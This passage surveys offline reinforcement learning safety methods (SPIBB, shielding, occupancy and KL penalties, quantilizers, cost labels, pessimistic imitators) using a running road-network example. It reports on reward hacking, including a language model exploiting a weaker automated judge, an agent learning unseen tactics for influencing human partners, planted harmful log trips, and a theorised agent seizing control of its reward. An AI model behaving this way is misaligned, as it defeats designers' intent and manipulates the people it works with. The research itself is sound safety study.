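Their method, SPIBB, needs less data because it falls back on the behavior policy. It copies the behavior policy's probability for any action with too few records and gives the remaining probability to the best of the other actions. With a threshold of 20 records and the original log, where fifty vehicles made each turn, the resulting policy always turns to G. If only one vehicle in a hundred had gone to G, the policy would take that turn 1% of the time and lose most of the benefit of the join. If ten thousand vehicles in a million had gone to G, it would take that turn every time. CQL would penalize the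 turn equally in these last two cases.

SPIBB needs the behavior policy, which is often unknown when people supervised the data collection. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, prove similar guarantees for SPIBB with a behavior policy estimated from the logged data, and find little loss of performance.

For SPIBB, the shortfall ζ in the theorem is

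(4V/(1 − γ)) √((2/N∧) log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − (Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(πᵦ)),

where N∧ is the threshold and Ĵ is the return in the fitted model. Later experiments with the method used thresholds between 3 and 7. On a grid like the one above, a threshold of 7 gives a shortfall of more than 200 times the largest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The case for such thresholds rests on experiments. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random logs per environment and found that SPIBB did better than earlier methods both on average and in the worst runs.

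Even a tight guarantee would cover only return. Suppose driving to G injures a bystander once in a hundred trips and the reward ignores it. A policy that always goes to G raises the average return from 5 to 8 and doubles the injuries. Penalizing injuries in the reward would help, but a large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh the penalty. SPIBB can also preserve existing harm. If one recorded driver in a hundred went into the river, and there are too few such records to judge that action, the policy will keep driving into the river at the same rate. Laroche and colleagues tested a variant that may drop such actions, and it was even safer in their experiments, but the proof does not cover it.

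Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the same distinction between return and safety, and add a separate safety constraint. The user supplies a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and a map of which transitions are possible. From the log, the method computes an interval for each transition's probability:

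estimated probability ± √(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of records for that state and action and δ is here the error allowed for a single transition. It then works out, for the worst case within these intervals, how likely each action is to lead to an unsafe state before a target. A "shield" removes the actions whose risk exceeds a limit θ, from the behavior policy as well as the learned one.

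With fifty safe drives from B to G and δ = 0.05, the worst-case risk of a crash is about 19%. A 20% limit on this risk would allow the drive, but a 1% limit would require more than 18,000 safe drives. Galesloot and colleagues used both limits, with the 1% limit applied in a Pacman maze with 118,000 states.

Each experiment ran 1,000 times. In the Pacman maze, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it, at every log size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies almost never fell in, but with little data they also never reached the goal. The shield checks only the risk from the current state onward, so the total risk over a run can exceed θ. It also protects only against dangers the user has listed.

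### Training on wrong rewards

If the logged data itself keeps a policy from behaving badly, the reward should matter less. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five methods: CQL, IQL, Decision Transformer, ATAC and PSPI. For the last two, they could prove that pessimism works as intended.

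The most striking results come from D4RL's one-legged hopping robot, which earns reward for staying upright and moving forward. The negated reward penalizes both. The scores below measure performance on the true task:

| Log | Method | Recorded runs | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | ATAC | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
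| Random actions | CQL | 1.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Half-trained policy | ATAC | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Half-trained policy | CQL | 44.3 | 53.3 | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Training history | ATAC | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Training history | CQL | 15.0 | 26.7 | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

ATAC, run with negated rewards on the half-trained policy's data, kept the robot upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recorded runs.

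Li and colleagues explain this by treating pessimism as a constraint. A sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximizes whatever reward it is given while staying within the data's support. In the hopper logs, a fall ends the run, so a policy must stay upright to remain within the data for long. Longer runs also score higher. A log has a *positive data bias* if every policy that stays within it and does well on the wrong reward also does well on the true one.

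Their theorem assumes that the best policy has a finite density ratio, that the learner is pessimistic enough and that the log has this bias. Then, for every wrong reward in a given class, two quantities are at most of order ι:

- the gap between the best policy's true return and the learned policy's
- (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(the policy has left the support by step t)

The number ι shrinks toward 0 as the amount of data and the degree of pessimism grow. The limit on leaving the support holds even without the positive bias. So if the log covers only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within it, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability.

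The running example has no such bias, because all four routes stay within the support and have the same length. With negated rewards, the best choice within the support at B is C, so a vehicle from D earns 0 and one from A earns 4. The average falls from 5 in the log to 2. No vehicle drives into the river, but the policy is the worst possible on the recorded roads.

Benchmark logs without the bias gave similar results. Simulated cheetah runs all last 1,000 steps, and wrong rewards there mostly produced policies no better than cloning. The hopper's training history contains many ways of staying upright, and every wrong reward lowered scores on it. This is a problem for stitching, because a varied log that gives a learner more fragments to join also gives it more behaviors to choose from when the reward is wrong.

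The results are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. Li and colleagues removed the final transition of each fall from the hopper logs before training on wrong rewards, because otherwise a policy could have stayed within the data by falling. They also chose the degree of pessimism for each combination of log and wrong reward by running the trained policies and keeping the setting that scored best, which someone with only the log and a wrong reward couldn't do.

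The safety experiments used 16 logs from SafetyGymnasium, in which a simulated point or car performs tasks while avoiding hazards. Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a nonzero cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. By the benchmark's standard, an agent is safe if its total cost is at most about 34. ATAC met this standard on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. The best specialized safe-learning method for each task, trained on the full log with cost labels, met it on 7.

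That is a good result for such a simple filter, but it doesn't match the theory. The filtered logs contained no cost, so all the cost came from steps outside them. On the four tasks that involve circling, ATAC's total cost ranged from about 96 to 204. The filter may contribute to these costs, because deleting costly transitions cuts trajectories off just before the harm, like the trips that stopped at the riverbank. Li and colleagues suspect that these logs are hard to learn from safely, since other methods also struggled with them. They also acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for how hard it is to find a policy that stays within the support.

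*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), a later medical study, found similar robustness. It trained an offline method called PAINT to control patients' blood sugar according to their preferences, and reversed the sign of some or all of the preference labels. Performance fell significantly only when all the labels were wrong. The paper attributes this to pessimism and suggests that the demonstrators already pursued the main safety goals.

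The same robustness becomes a problem when the logged data is biased. Li and colleagues warn that if the bias conflicts with what the user wants, even the correct reward won't produce the intended behavior. A policy may also learn gender or racial bias from the data, and relabeling the rewards won't easily remove it.

### Limiting occupancy instead of action probabilities

Laidlaw and colleagues study *reward hacking*, in which a policy does well on the reward it receives but badly on what the designer wanted. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars influence the traffic around them, and the designer rewards a high average speed. The cars learn to block the on-ramps, which speeds up highway traffic but leaves drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

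Average speed is still a reasonable measure of ordinary driving, where faster traffic usually means shorter trips. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a *proxy* as a reward R̃ whose correlation r with the true reward R is positive over the states and actions that an acceptable base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing R̃ produces a lower true return than the base policy's. The correlation usually breaks down because the new policy visits states and actions that the base policy rarely visited.

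To limit this, they penalize the distance between occupancies, measured by the chi-squared divergence

χ² = Σ d(s, a)²/μ(s, a) − 1,

where μ is now the base policy's occupancy. This is never more than C − 1. If the policy stays within the base policy's support, then

(J(π, R) − J(πᵦ, R))/σ ≥ (1/r) [(J(π, R̃) − J(πᵦ, R̃))/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here πᵦ is the base policy, σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under πᵦ, and J is the average reward per step. If the right-hand side is positive, the true return has improved.

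If the base policy is the log's average behavior and the proxy is the recorded rewards, always turning to G raises the average reward per step from 2.5 to 4 when half the trips start at each place. That is a gain of 0.58 standard deviations (σ̃ ≈ 2.6), and the divergence χ² is 0.5. The right-hand side is positive whenever r exceeds about 0.58, so a moderately good proxy guarantees that the stitched policy improves the true reward. But the designer can't calculate r without knowing the true reward.

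Penalizing a policy for deviating from the base policy's action probabilities doesn't guarantee a limit on how far the true return can fall. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward favored spending less on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee such a limit.

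They compared the two approaches by training policies on the proxy and measuring the true return (in thousands for traffic and glucose, with higher values better). Both penalties in the table use the chi-squared divergence:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
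| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Each penalty prevented the worst outcomes, but only the occupancy penalty clearly improved on the base policy in all four tasks. The table reports each penalty at the strength that gave the best true return, and a designer wouldn't know the true return. The policies also trained online, where an algorithm can observe its own occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues leave open whether offline RL would prevent reward hacking. The wrong-reward experiments suggest that it can, if the log has the right bias.

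### Later tests

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained with the occupancy penalty still visited state-action pairs the base policy never did. The penalty for such pairs is unbounded in theory, but in practice a neural network estimates the ratio d/μ, and the original implementation trained that network too briefly to detect these visits. Training it more thoroughly reduced them significantly.

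Liu and colleagues also trained policies against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. These policies had better worst-case results than those trained with the original penalty. The results exclude trajectories that reached state-action pairs outside the support, where a reward can be arbitrarily bad. Their network detected no such trajectories on the glucose and pandemic tasks, but they acknowledge that it may have missed some.

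Language models provide a test of penalties on action probabilities. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a language model to score well with a weaker automated judge, with a penalty for departing from its original behavior. The experimenters tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, as well as no penalty. According to a stronger judge, all the resulting models exploited the weaker judge in similar ways. When a model gives a single response, its occupancy and its action probabilities are equivalent, so penalizing changes in occupancy instead wouldn't have helped. The penalty was a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a larger weight or the chi-squared divergence might have worked better.

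A more basic difficulty is that an occupancy penalty may not rank the desired policy first, whatever its weight. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in small grid worlds by checking whether any weight ranks a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe policy and a policy that exploits the reward. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, no weight did so in two of four grid worlds, in any of ten training runs. In the other two, the result depended on how the policies chose their actions.

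A penalty on distance from the data treats good and bad departures of the same size alike. Suppose one in a hundred recorded vehicles turned from B to G, and another one in a hundred took a road that harms bystanders but has a higher recorded reward. A policy that always goes to G and a policy that always takes the harmful road are equally far from the data. If the penalty is weak enough to allow the useful turn to G, the learned policy would take the harmful road instead, because its recorded reward is higher.

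## Harms that staying within the data does not prevent

Some harms come from combining steps that are each harmless alone. Suppose vehicles from A carry a chemical that a furnace at G would ignite. Driving from A to B is harmless, and so is driving from B to G in a vehicle that came from D. An accident happens only when a vehicle passes through A and ends at G.

No trip in the log ends in an accident. If half the trips start at A, 25% of a behavior-cloned policy's runs end in one, because the policy sends half of the vehicles from A to G. The stitched policy sends every vehicle from A to G, so 50% of its runs end in an accident, even though every step of those runs lies within the support of the data.

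The clone's accident rate is more surprising because its occupancy matches the log's exactly, which makes its density ratio 1. The earlier bound limits a policy's cost to the density ratio times the log's cost, so it would put the clone's accident rate at 0. That bound doesn't apply here because it requires a fixed cost for each state-action pair. The state contains only the location, so the drive from B to G is a single pair, but its cost would have to be 1 for vehicles from A and 0 for vehicles from D.

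### Twenty harmless choices

The gap can be very large on longer routes. Suppose a truck route has 20 junctions, and at each one the driver either takes a rest break or skips it. In the log, both choices are equally common, drivers choose independently at each junction, and both choices lead to the next junction. Skipping a break saves ten minutes, which the reward includes, but neither the reward nor the state description includes fatigue.

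If a driver who skips all 20 breaks falls asleep and crashes, a clone that skips each break with probability 1/2 crashes with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million runs. A learner that uses value backups assigns a higher value to skipping at every junction, so it skips all 20 breaks and crashes on every run.

Skipping the break at any given junction makes up 1/20 of the stitched policy's steps and 1/40 of the steps in the log, so the density ratio is only 2. The ratio was 1,024 on the earlier route with ten junctions, where recorded vehicles that turned off never came back. Here the paths from the two choices always rejoin, so every step stays common in the log. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed would be only 1.

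This is a worst case, because the reward happens to favor exactly the harmful sequence. A policy that made its 20 choices for unrelated reasons would produce that sequence about once in a million runs. But rewards often favor harmful behavior when each step brings a small benefit and the damage builds up. Harm also rarely requires one exact sequence. If skipping 16 or more of the 20 breaks is enough to cause a crash, the clone crashes on 0.6% of its runs, and the stitched policy still crashes on all of them.

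### Limits on whole trajectories

A limit on the probability of whole trajectories would cover such harms. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule that can provide such a limit. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a *quantilizer* starts from a distribution over actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q.

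The "actions" can be entire trajectories. If p(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ in the base distribution, the quantilizer's probability P(τ) is at most p(τ)/q. For any cost c(τ) that is never negative,

Σ P(τ) c(τ) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(τ) c(τ).

The cost can be any function of the sequence, and nobody has to know that function. With q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times the expected cost under the base distribution. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

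On the truck route, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and the clone as its base skips an average of 15.7 breaks, while the clone skips 10 and the stitched policy skips 20. The quantilizer skips all 20 on at most one run in about 10,500. But if 16 skipped breaks cause a crash, it crashes on 59% of runs, exactly 100 times the clone's rate. The guarantee is useful only for harms that are very rare in the base distribution.

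It also depends on applying the rule to the whole route. With q = 1/2, a quantilizer that chose separately at each junction would skip every break, and its bound would be 2²⁰ instead of 2. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

The choice of base distribution determines whether any stitching takes place. If the base is the set of recorded trips, a vehicle from A can only go to C, as every recorded vehicle from A did. If the base is the clone, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 always takes the route A, B, G and earns 10. Its accident rate from A is 100%, twice the clone's rate of 50%. The bound holds, but it only limits accidents relative to the clone's rate, and the clone already causes accidents that the log doesn't contain.

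*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay about building quantilizers from language models, is pessimistic about the trade-off. One can ask a model trained on human text for the plan of a good and capable person, sample several plans and keep the best. But the more samples one draws, the further the best one tends to be from ordinary human behavior, and it might come from the model imitating a deceptive AI. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a quantilizer needs roughly 1/q samples for each output. Getting all 20 choices on the truck route this way would take about a million samples.

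One commenter on the essay replied that quantilizers only have to be safer than systems that optimize without any base distribution. The commenter thought the safety lost through filtering matters less than the possibility that the training distribution was already unsafe. The accidents in the clone's runs are a simple example of harm from an unsafe training distribution.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), expects that limiting the amount of optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favorable to *myopic* training, which ignores outcomes beyond a short time horizon, and cites work in which this prevented language-model agents from exploiting their reward over several steps. Myopia also weakens stitching, which depends on rewards further ahead. It wouldn't prevent the crash on the truck route, though,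 because each skipped break is rewarded immediately. The training in the cited work combined myopia with an overseer's approval of each step, and an overseer who noticed the missed breaks could intervene.

### Adding history to the state description

Adding the history to the state description removes the stitching (see the first section), but it also restores the bound. Both effects follow in a few lines from the definitions alone.

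Let the state be the entire history of the run so far. The last state-action pair of a run then identifies the complete trajectory τ, so one can charge any cost c(τ) to the last step. The density ratio becomes

C_history = max over τ of P_π(τ)/P_log(τ),

where P_π(τ) and P_log(τ) are the probabilities of the trajectory under the policy and in the data distribution. The bound now covers every cost that is never negative, whatever the harm depends on in the recorded sequence:

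E_π[c(τ)] ≤ C_history · E_log[c(τ)].

C_history is finite only if the data distribution gives nonzero probability to every trajectory the policy can produce. The data give zero probability to the trajectory A, B, G, so C_history is not finite for the stitched policy. On the truck route, independent drivers would eventually produce every sequence, so C_history is finite, but it equals 2²⁰.

A more sophisticated constraint can't avoid this problem. Suppose a policy sometimes produces a trajectory that never occurs under the data distribution, and some harm occurs only on that trajectory. The rate of harm is zero under the data distribution and positive under the policy, so no multiple of the first rate can bound the second. A guarantee against every possible sequence-dependent harm therefore rules out all new sequences, including any that join A to G.

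Designers can still guard against particular harms. Recording whether a vehicle came from A prevents the dangerous join at B without affecting joins elsewhere. On the truck route, one could record the number of breaks skipped so far, which has 20 possible values at the last junction, compared with 524,288 for the full history. A learner could still combine choices from different trips, but only about six runs in a log of a thousand would skip 16 or more breaks, so a pessimistic learner would have little evidence for skipping that many.

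This works only if someone knows which part of the past matters for the harm. Automatic summaries don't solve the problem, because they keep what matters for the reward. Hong and colleagues, who proposed learning such summaries, measure the difference between two histories τ and τ′ by

d(τ, τ′) = |r(τ) − r(τ′)| + W(P(·|τ), P(·|τ′)),

where r is the expected next reward under the policy, P is the distribution of what follows, and W is a distance between distributions. Their method merges histories for which d is small. At B, a vehicle from A and one from D have the same rewards and the same roads ahead, so the method would merge them and restore the dangerous join.

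A network that receives the full history may still learn to treat such histories alike without explicit training. Hong and colleagues found that an existing offline RL method already did this on a log of human games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle. Explicit training for it changed the average score only from −2.21 to −2.19. The extra training helped more in a first-person maze, where it raised the average reward on the harder task from 0.43 to 0.58.

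### Influence that nobody demonstrated

A reader of Marks's essay warned that actions that each look human can add up to a plan no human would follow. The closest experimental example comes from the same three researchers, Hong, Levine and Dragan. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they wanted an agent to learn how to steer people toward better choices from a log in which nobody had successfully done so.

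The experiment used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players share a kitchen, collect ingredients, and cook, plate and deliver soup. The log held 20 games between pairs of people under the normal rules. In five more games, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to the counters, and the other player didn't know this. Each game lasted 1,200 steps.

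The researchers then changed the rewards. In one new task, a soup counted double if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another it counted double if it contained only tomatoes. They relabeled the log with the new rewards, trained an agent on it with CQL, and had the agent play with ten people. Each method played 30 games of 400 steps in each kitchen. The CQL agent earned more than a clone, a clone of the ten best recorded games, and an agent trained by self-play in a simulator.

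In the delivery task, the agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and walk away to fetch ingredients. In the game that Hong and colleagues illustrate, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. They checked that this tactic never appears in the log, although its parts do. Some players had picked up a plate by mistake and put it down again, and players sometimes picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. Value backups connect the two parts because high rewards followed states in which a plate was within the partner's reach.

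Here the influence was harmless, and the agent was rewarded for it. But a check of individual steps would pass a manipulative tactic just as easily, even though no one in the log manipulated anybody. Hong and colleagues raise this concern, citing recommender systems, where influence in pursuit of the wrong objective wastes people's time and can polarize them. They call for agents that account for their own uncertainty.

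Some evidence suggests that the agent changed its partners' behavior. Rewards were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, which the researchers attribute to better coordination. But part of the rise may be due to the time it takes to prepare the first soup and to people getting used to a new partner.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. In kitchens where players could block each other, the agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions until the partner went for tomatoes. All the methods earned about the same reward with a scripted partner that always chose onions, so the advantage with human partners probably came from influencing them. In this experiment, however, the researchers had encouraged attempts at influence by telling one player in each recorded pair about the tomato bonus, so the tactic may already have appeared in the recordings.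 No published follow-up seems to test either result in dialogue, which the researchers suggested as a more realistic setting.

### Facts missing from the log

Recorded behavior may have been safe because people knew something that the log omits. Suppose the bridge to G is closed on half of all days. Drivers hear about it on the radio, so they turn to G when the bridge is open and to C when it isn't. The log contains no accidents, and the two turns are equally common. A policy that always turns to G, without access to the radio, arrives at a closed bridge on half of its trips. A clone without the radio turns to G half the time, so it arrives at a closed bridge on a quarter of its trips.

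The numbers match those for the furnace, but here even the complete recorded history wouldn't help, because nothing in a vehicle's past shows whether the bridge is open. Similarly, if doctors withhold a drug from patients who look frail, and the records don't include frailty, the drug will look safe for everyone. More data from the same source wouldn't correct the mistake and would make it look better supported.

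A learner can sometimes infer the hidden fact. In the blocking experiment, the agent couldn't observe what its partner was planning, so Hong and colleagues trained a network to summarize the last few steps as a short list of numbers, z, that helps predict what happens next. The policy and the Q-function received z as an extra input. With human partners, this agent did better than one that received the recent history without the separate prediction task, and much better than one that received only the current state.

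An agent can infer a hidden fact this way only if the fact affects what the agent observes. A partner who plans to fetch onions starts walking toward them, but a vehicle may see no sign that a bridge is closed until it gets there. In that case, the remedy is to record what the drivers knew or to give the vehicle a radio.

### Rare and planted fragments

Even a rare harmful fragment can affect a learner that searches for high rewards. Suppose someone adds one false trip to the log, in which a vehicle takes a new road from B and receives a reward of 9. The road leads into the river. This trip is only one of the 101 recorded choices at B, but it has the highest recorded reward.

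The table shows how often several learners would take that road if they fitted the log perfectly. For comparison, it repeats how often they would turn to G with the earlier log where only one vehicle in a hundred did.

| Learner | Takes the rare good turn | Takes the planted road |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1% | 1% |
| CQL's objective, α = 1 | 4% | 3% |
| IQL's weighted cloning, κ = 1 | 80% | 29% |
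| Backups in a table | 100% | 100% |

The learners that make good use of a rare fragment are also the ones misled by a planted fragment. This is hard to avoid because real and planted fragments both look like a rare action with a high reward. An attacker who can write any reward can mislead them more often. If the false trip records a reward of 20, IQL takes the road almost every time, while the rate at which CQL takes it rises only to 9%.

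Requiring several records of an action before trusting it helps somewhat. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB would give the planted road the same 1% probability as the clone does, and the attacker would need 20 false trips instead of one. But it would also discard a real discovery that had only 19 records. A better defense is to check where the data came from, or to have someone inspect the few fragments that a stitched route depends on.

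### Cost labels

The most direct reply to harms that do occur in the log is to label them. *Offline safe RL* gives each step a cost as well as a reward, and looks for the policy with the highest return whose expected total cost stays below a limit κ. A common method combines the two in one objective,

E[return] − λ(E[cost] − κ),

and raises the weight λ while the policy exceeds the limit. If the river road in the planted trip had a high cost label, a large enough λ would cancel its reward. An attacker who controls the labels would of course leave that one out.

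Staying close to the data can make a policy less safe. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, call a dataset *tempting* if the policy that produced it earns more reward than the best safe policy could. Most offline methods push the learned policy toward the recorded behavior, which is unsafe in a tempting dataset. In a *conservative* dataset, where both costs and rewards are low, imitating the recorded behavior lowers performance.

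Yao and colleagues first tried giving safe, high-reward data more weight. This worked when the dataset covered the full range of behavior, but not on tempting data, which lacked the necessary examples. OASIS therefore uses a diffusion model to generate new trajectories with a requested cost and return, stitched from pieces of suboptimal ones. Other networks infer the actions and assign the rewards and costs. The resulting policies kept to the cost limits better than those from earlier methods. But because the trajectories are artificial, a bad join or a wrong cost label could make an unsafe route look safe.

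Cost labels don't prevent the furnace accident at G. OASIS assigns costs to single steps, so its labels can't single out trips that started at A and ended at G unless the state description includes the origin. No recorded trip had that accident, so there is nothing to label, and someone would have to foresee it.

A limit on the total cost of a run would suit the truck route better. If each skipped break costs 1, a limit of 15 would keep a driver below the number of skipped breaks at which crashes occur. One way to impose such a limit is to extend return conditioning so that the user requests both a return and a total cost. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies trained this way often miss the requested cost. The policies exceeded it on some tasks, stayed needlessly far below it on others, and did both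 on some, depending on the request.

Wachi and colleagues' method, PLS, adjusts the requested return and cost after training. It runs the policy with different requests, records the actual returns and costs, and fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to predict these results from the request. It then uses the model to choose requests that improve the return while keeping the cost within the limit with high probability. They prove a guarantee for this procedure under several assumptions, including a nearly deterministic environment and enough recorded runs with returns and costs like those requested.

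However, the limit applies to the *average* cost. A policy that skips all 20 breaks on three quarters of its runs and none on the rest averages 15 skipped breaks per run, but still crashes on most runs. Preventing this would require a limit on every run, or a cost of 1 for each run that skips 16 or more breaks. PLS also has to run the policy in the real environment, so it isn't purely offline.

### When the model gives every action some probability

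A table of recorded actions shows exactly which actions are in the support, but a trained network rarely has such a clear boundary. The usual output layer for discrete choices gives every action a positive probability, including actions that no recorded person took. If a clone gives the river road a probability of 0.1% at B, it has a 63% chance of taking that road at least once in 1,000 visits to B. If "within the support" means any action to which the clone gives a positive probability, then every action is within the support.

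A common safeguard for language models is to penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model that imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this can fail even if the people would never behave badly. Suppose a driver never takes the river road, but a model that imitates the driver takes it 0.1% of the time. If the agent also takes it 0.1% of the time, its divergence from the imitator is 0, but its divergence from the driver is infinite because the driver's probability of taking that road is 0.

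The main theorem of "RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" concerns an idealized imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the data and prefers simple ones. In a situation unlike any before, the imitator gives some probability to people suddenly following a simple new rule. An agent that seeks reward can then adopt that rule, which adds only a modest, one-time amount to its divergence from the imitator. More data doesn't help much, since simple new situations keep arising.

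Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern with Mixtral, an older open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The experiment limited the agent's total divergence from the original model over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned the agent half the maximum reward. A language model that compared pairs of transcripts rated the original teacher better about 89% of the time.

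The first few empty replies used most of the divergence budget. After that, the model itself gave further empty replies a higher probability, so continuing added little divergence. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of empty replies, even though the average divergence per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence. The truck route supports this. Each junction contributes only about 0.7, but skipping all 20 breaks gives a total divergence from the clone of 20 log 2, or about 13.9, which would fit within the budget of 20.

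The paper acknowledges that the idealized imitator is unrealistic and that the teacher's silence is bad but not catastrophic. The experiment confirms that an agent can find and amplify simple behavior that people in the training data would rarely show. It doesn't test the theorem's more alarming suggestion, that such an agent could seize control of its own reward.

### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one from earlier work by Cohen and others. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of how people behave, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns:

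ν(a | history) = min over plausible explanations m of m(a | history).

These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help.

Suppose the log contains only three trips from A, all to C. Perhaps drivers from A always go to C, or they use either road and happened to choose C three times. The first explanation gives G a probability of 0 and the second gives it 1/2, so the minimum is 0. For C, the probabilities are 1 and 1/2, so the minimum is 1/2. The imitator therefore drives to C half the time and asks for help the other half. After fifty trips, all to C, the second explanation is no longer plausible, and the imitator always goes to C.

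This imitator doesn't join A to G by itself in either case, and an agent with any finite limit on its divergence from the imitator can't either. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, such an agent never does anything the demonstrators would never do in the same situation. An ordinary imitator doesn't guarantee this.

This approach still faces the trade-off over history but makes it easier to manage. The imitator takes the whole history into account, which blocks new sequences, and a person can then approve the useful ones. Someone who knows about the furnace would refuse the trip from A to G, but would demonstrate it if there were no furnace. According to the theory, requests for help also become rare, because the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite.

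The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute this imitator for realistic problems. An obvious approximation is to train several networks and take the lowest probability, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the same explanation may be missing from all the networks. An imitator that is too cautious may also never act. The person who answers has to recognize the danger, which is easy with a known furnace and much harder with a subtle form of influence.

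### Relaxing the constraint for performance

Restricting the learner to recorded behavior limits performance, so some research is loosening the restriction. ASTRO adds new connecting actions to the log. Chen, Zhu and Ji argue in *ISEP* (2026) that strict constraints suppress good behavior that is rare in the log, so they change how the learner estimates values.

ISEP modifies IQL by adding, with weight p, the estimated values of actions that the current policy proposes, including unrecorded ones. When p is 0, it uses only recorded actions. In a test where 90% of the recorded actions clustered around a mediocre choice and 10% around the best one, the policy stayed with the mediocre cluster at p = 0 and moved to the better cluster at p = 0.5.

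The version of ISEP with a more expressive policy scored 101.3 on a log from a half-trained hopping robot, compared with 67.0 for IQL. On similar logs, it scored 59.9 compared with IQL's 47.5 for a running robot, and 90.4 compared with 78.3 for a walking robot. Some of this gain may come from the more expressive policy, since the simpler version of ISEP scored 79.1, 49.3 and 82.1 on the same logs.

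Chen and colleagues call the expansion safe because they can prove that the estimated value of a state never exceeds the best achievable value. This proof concerns errors in the estimates, and their own example shows that it does little to limit harm. They recorded 10,000 random actions in a square where the reward peaked at 100 in the corner at (2, 2). A danger zone with a reward of −1,000 lay outside the square at (4, 4). The policy went slightly beyond the recorded actions and did well when p was 0.3 or 0.5, but it entered the danger zone when p was 1.

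An offline learner cannot determine which of these settings is safe. The recorded rewards follow a smooth formula that predicts a reward of 20 when extended to (4, 4), and the log contains no evidence against that prediction. Whoever sets p therefore has to learn about the danger zone from another source.
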